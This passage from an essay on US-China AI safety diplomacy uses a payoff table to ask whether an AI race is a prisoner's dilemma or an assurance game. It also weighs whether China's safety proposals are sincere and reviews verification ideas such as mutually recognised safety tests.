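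The participants chose to attend meetings about extreme risk, so their agreement is a poor guide to what most scientists in either country think. It does show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on specific wording, including particular things a machine should never do. Several Chinese signatories also advise the government. Before the 2025 conference, Hinton, Yao and others met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. According to the official account, Chen called for a global framework to keep AI "beneficial, safe, and fair". WAICO's founding agreement lists the same aims, but the red lines do not appear in published accounts of it.

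### "They will not slow down, so we cannot"

The case against an American slowdown has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, and a simple example shows what that requires. Suppose a country that races ahead alone gains 3 points and the country left behind loses 3. Each country that races also adds to the risk of a catastrophe, and this added risk lowers both countries' scores by 1 point on average. If both race, neither gains a lead and each loses 2 points on average. America's score comes first in each cell of the table.

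| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America slows** | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| **America races** | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

America does better by racing whether China slows (scoring 2 rather than 0) or races (−2 rather than −4). China faces the same choice, so both race and score −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get by slowing together.

Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the gain from a lead (G), the loss from falling behind (L), and the expected harm from one more country racing (R). Racing is the better choice against a rival that slows only if G is greater than R, and against a rival that races only if L is greater than R. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if both conditions hold.

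If the gain from a lead were just half a point, racing alone would score −0.5, and each country would prefer to slow down as long as it was sure the other would too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The two countries would need a reliable way to check on each other, but neither would have a reason to cheat. If R rose to 4, above both G and L, each country would do better by slowing down, no matter what the other did.

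People who believe the first superintelligence brings a decisive advantage will put G and L very high, while Matt Sheehan and the nuclear specialists he cites would put them much lower. China's warnings about human survival suggest that some officials take R seriously, but CAICT's medium-to-low priority suggests that regulators think the worst harm is unlikely soon. If those regulators think it less likely than American developers do, one government may face a dilemma while the other only needs assurance.

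The example also assumes that each country's speed is independent of the other's. If Chinese laboratories rely heavily on distilling American models, an American slowdown would slow China too, even without an agreement. Otherwise, they could continue at nearly full speed.

The two countries can decide repeatedly whether to slow down. America has a lead of roughly four to six months, so it could slow for a month or two, watch what Chinese laboratories did and speed up again if they did not follow. Repeating the decision makes cooperation easier because each side can punish the other for cheating. But this depends on noticing the cheating in time, and current estimates of China's computing power are too rough to guarantee that.

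Gao Wen's remark and the foreign ministry's reply show that China has not volunteered to slow down, but no public record shows it refusing a firm offer that would bind both China and the United States. The premise that China "will not slow down" is therefore weaker than it sounds. A Chinese official who heard House Speaker Mike Johnson rule out a moratorium could make the same argument about America. Even a true prisoner's dilemma only rules out slowing down alone and unconditionally, and it gives both countries a reason to want an agreement they can verify.

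### Sincere, instrumental or both?

Before one of the Trump-Xi summits, McGuire predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommended a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. China's record gives some support to this prediction. Its proposals have required it to give up little, and its contacts' requests to Washington are more often about sanctions and chips than about safety. In October 2026 it also proposed its own restrictions on AI exports while criticising American ones.

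But pressure could also make a good-faith agreement less likely. Chinese officials already suspect that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back, and tying tighter controls to a safety dialogue would strengthen that suspicion. China's emphasis on human control also predates the current talks. It was in the 2023 initiative, and Li Qiang repeated it at WAIC in 2025, when Washington was showing little interest in the subject.

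A government that sincerely fears AI accidents can also want customers, allies and fewer chip restrictions, and WAICO serves several of those aims. Measures that would require China to give something up are better evidence of its motives, but there are few so far. One is mutual recognition of safety tests, which China proposed in 2025 and which would require it to accept foreign testers' results on Chinese models. Another would be an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the UN's nuclear agency. Several people at WAIC in 2026 told Graylin, unprompted, that they supported such a standard.

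Graylin accepts the sceptics' view of China's motives but not their conclusion. He judges an arrangement by whether it improves on the present one and gives each side a new way to check on the other. He takes as his model the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules to prevent collisions while remaining enemies. For AI, he suggests shared terms for describing incidents, tests that both countries recognise, and a trial in which Washington takes a few of the less sensitive Chinese companies off its lists on conditions it could later enforce.
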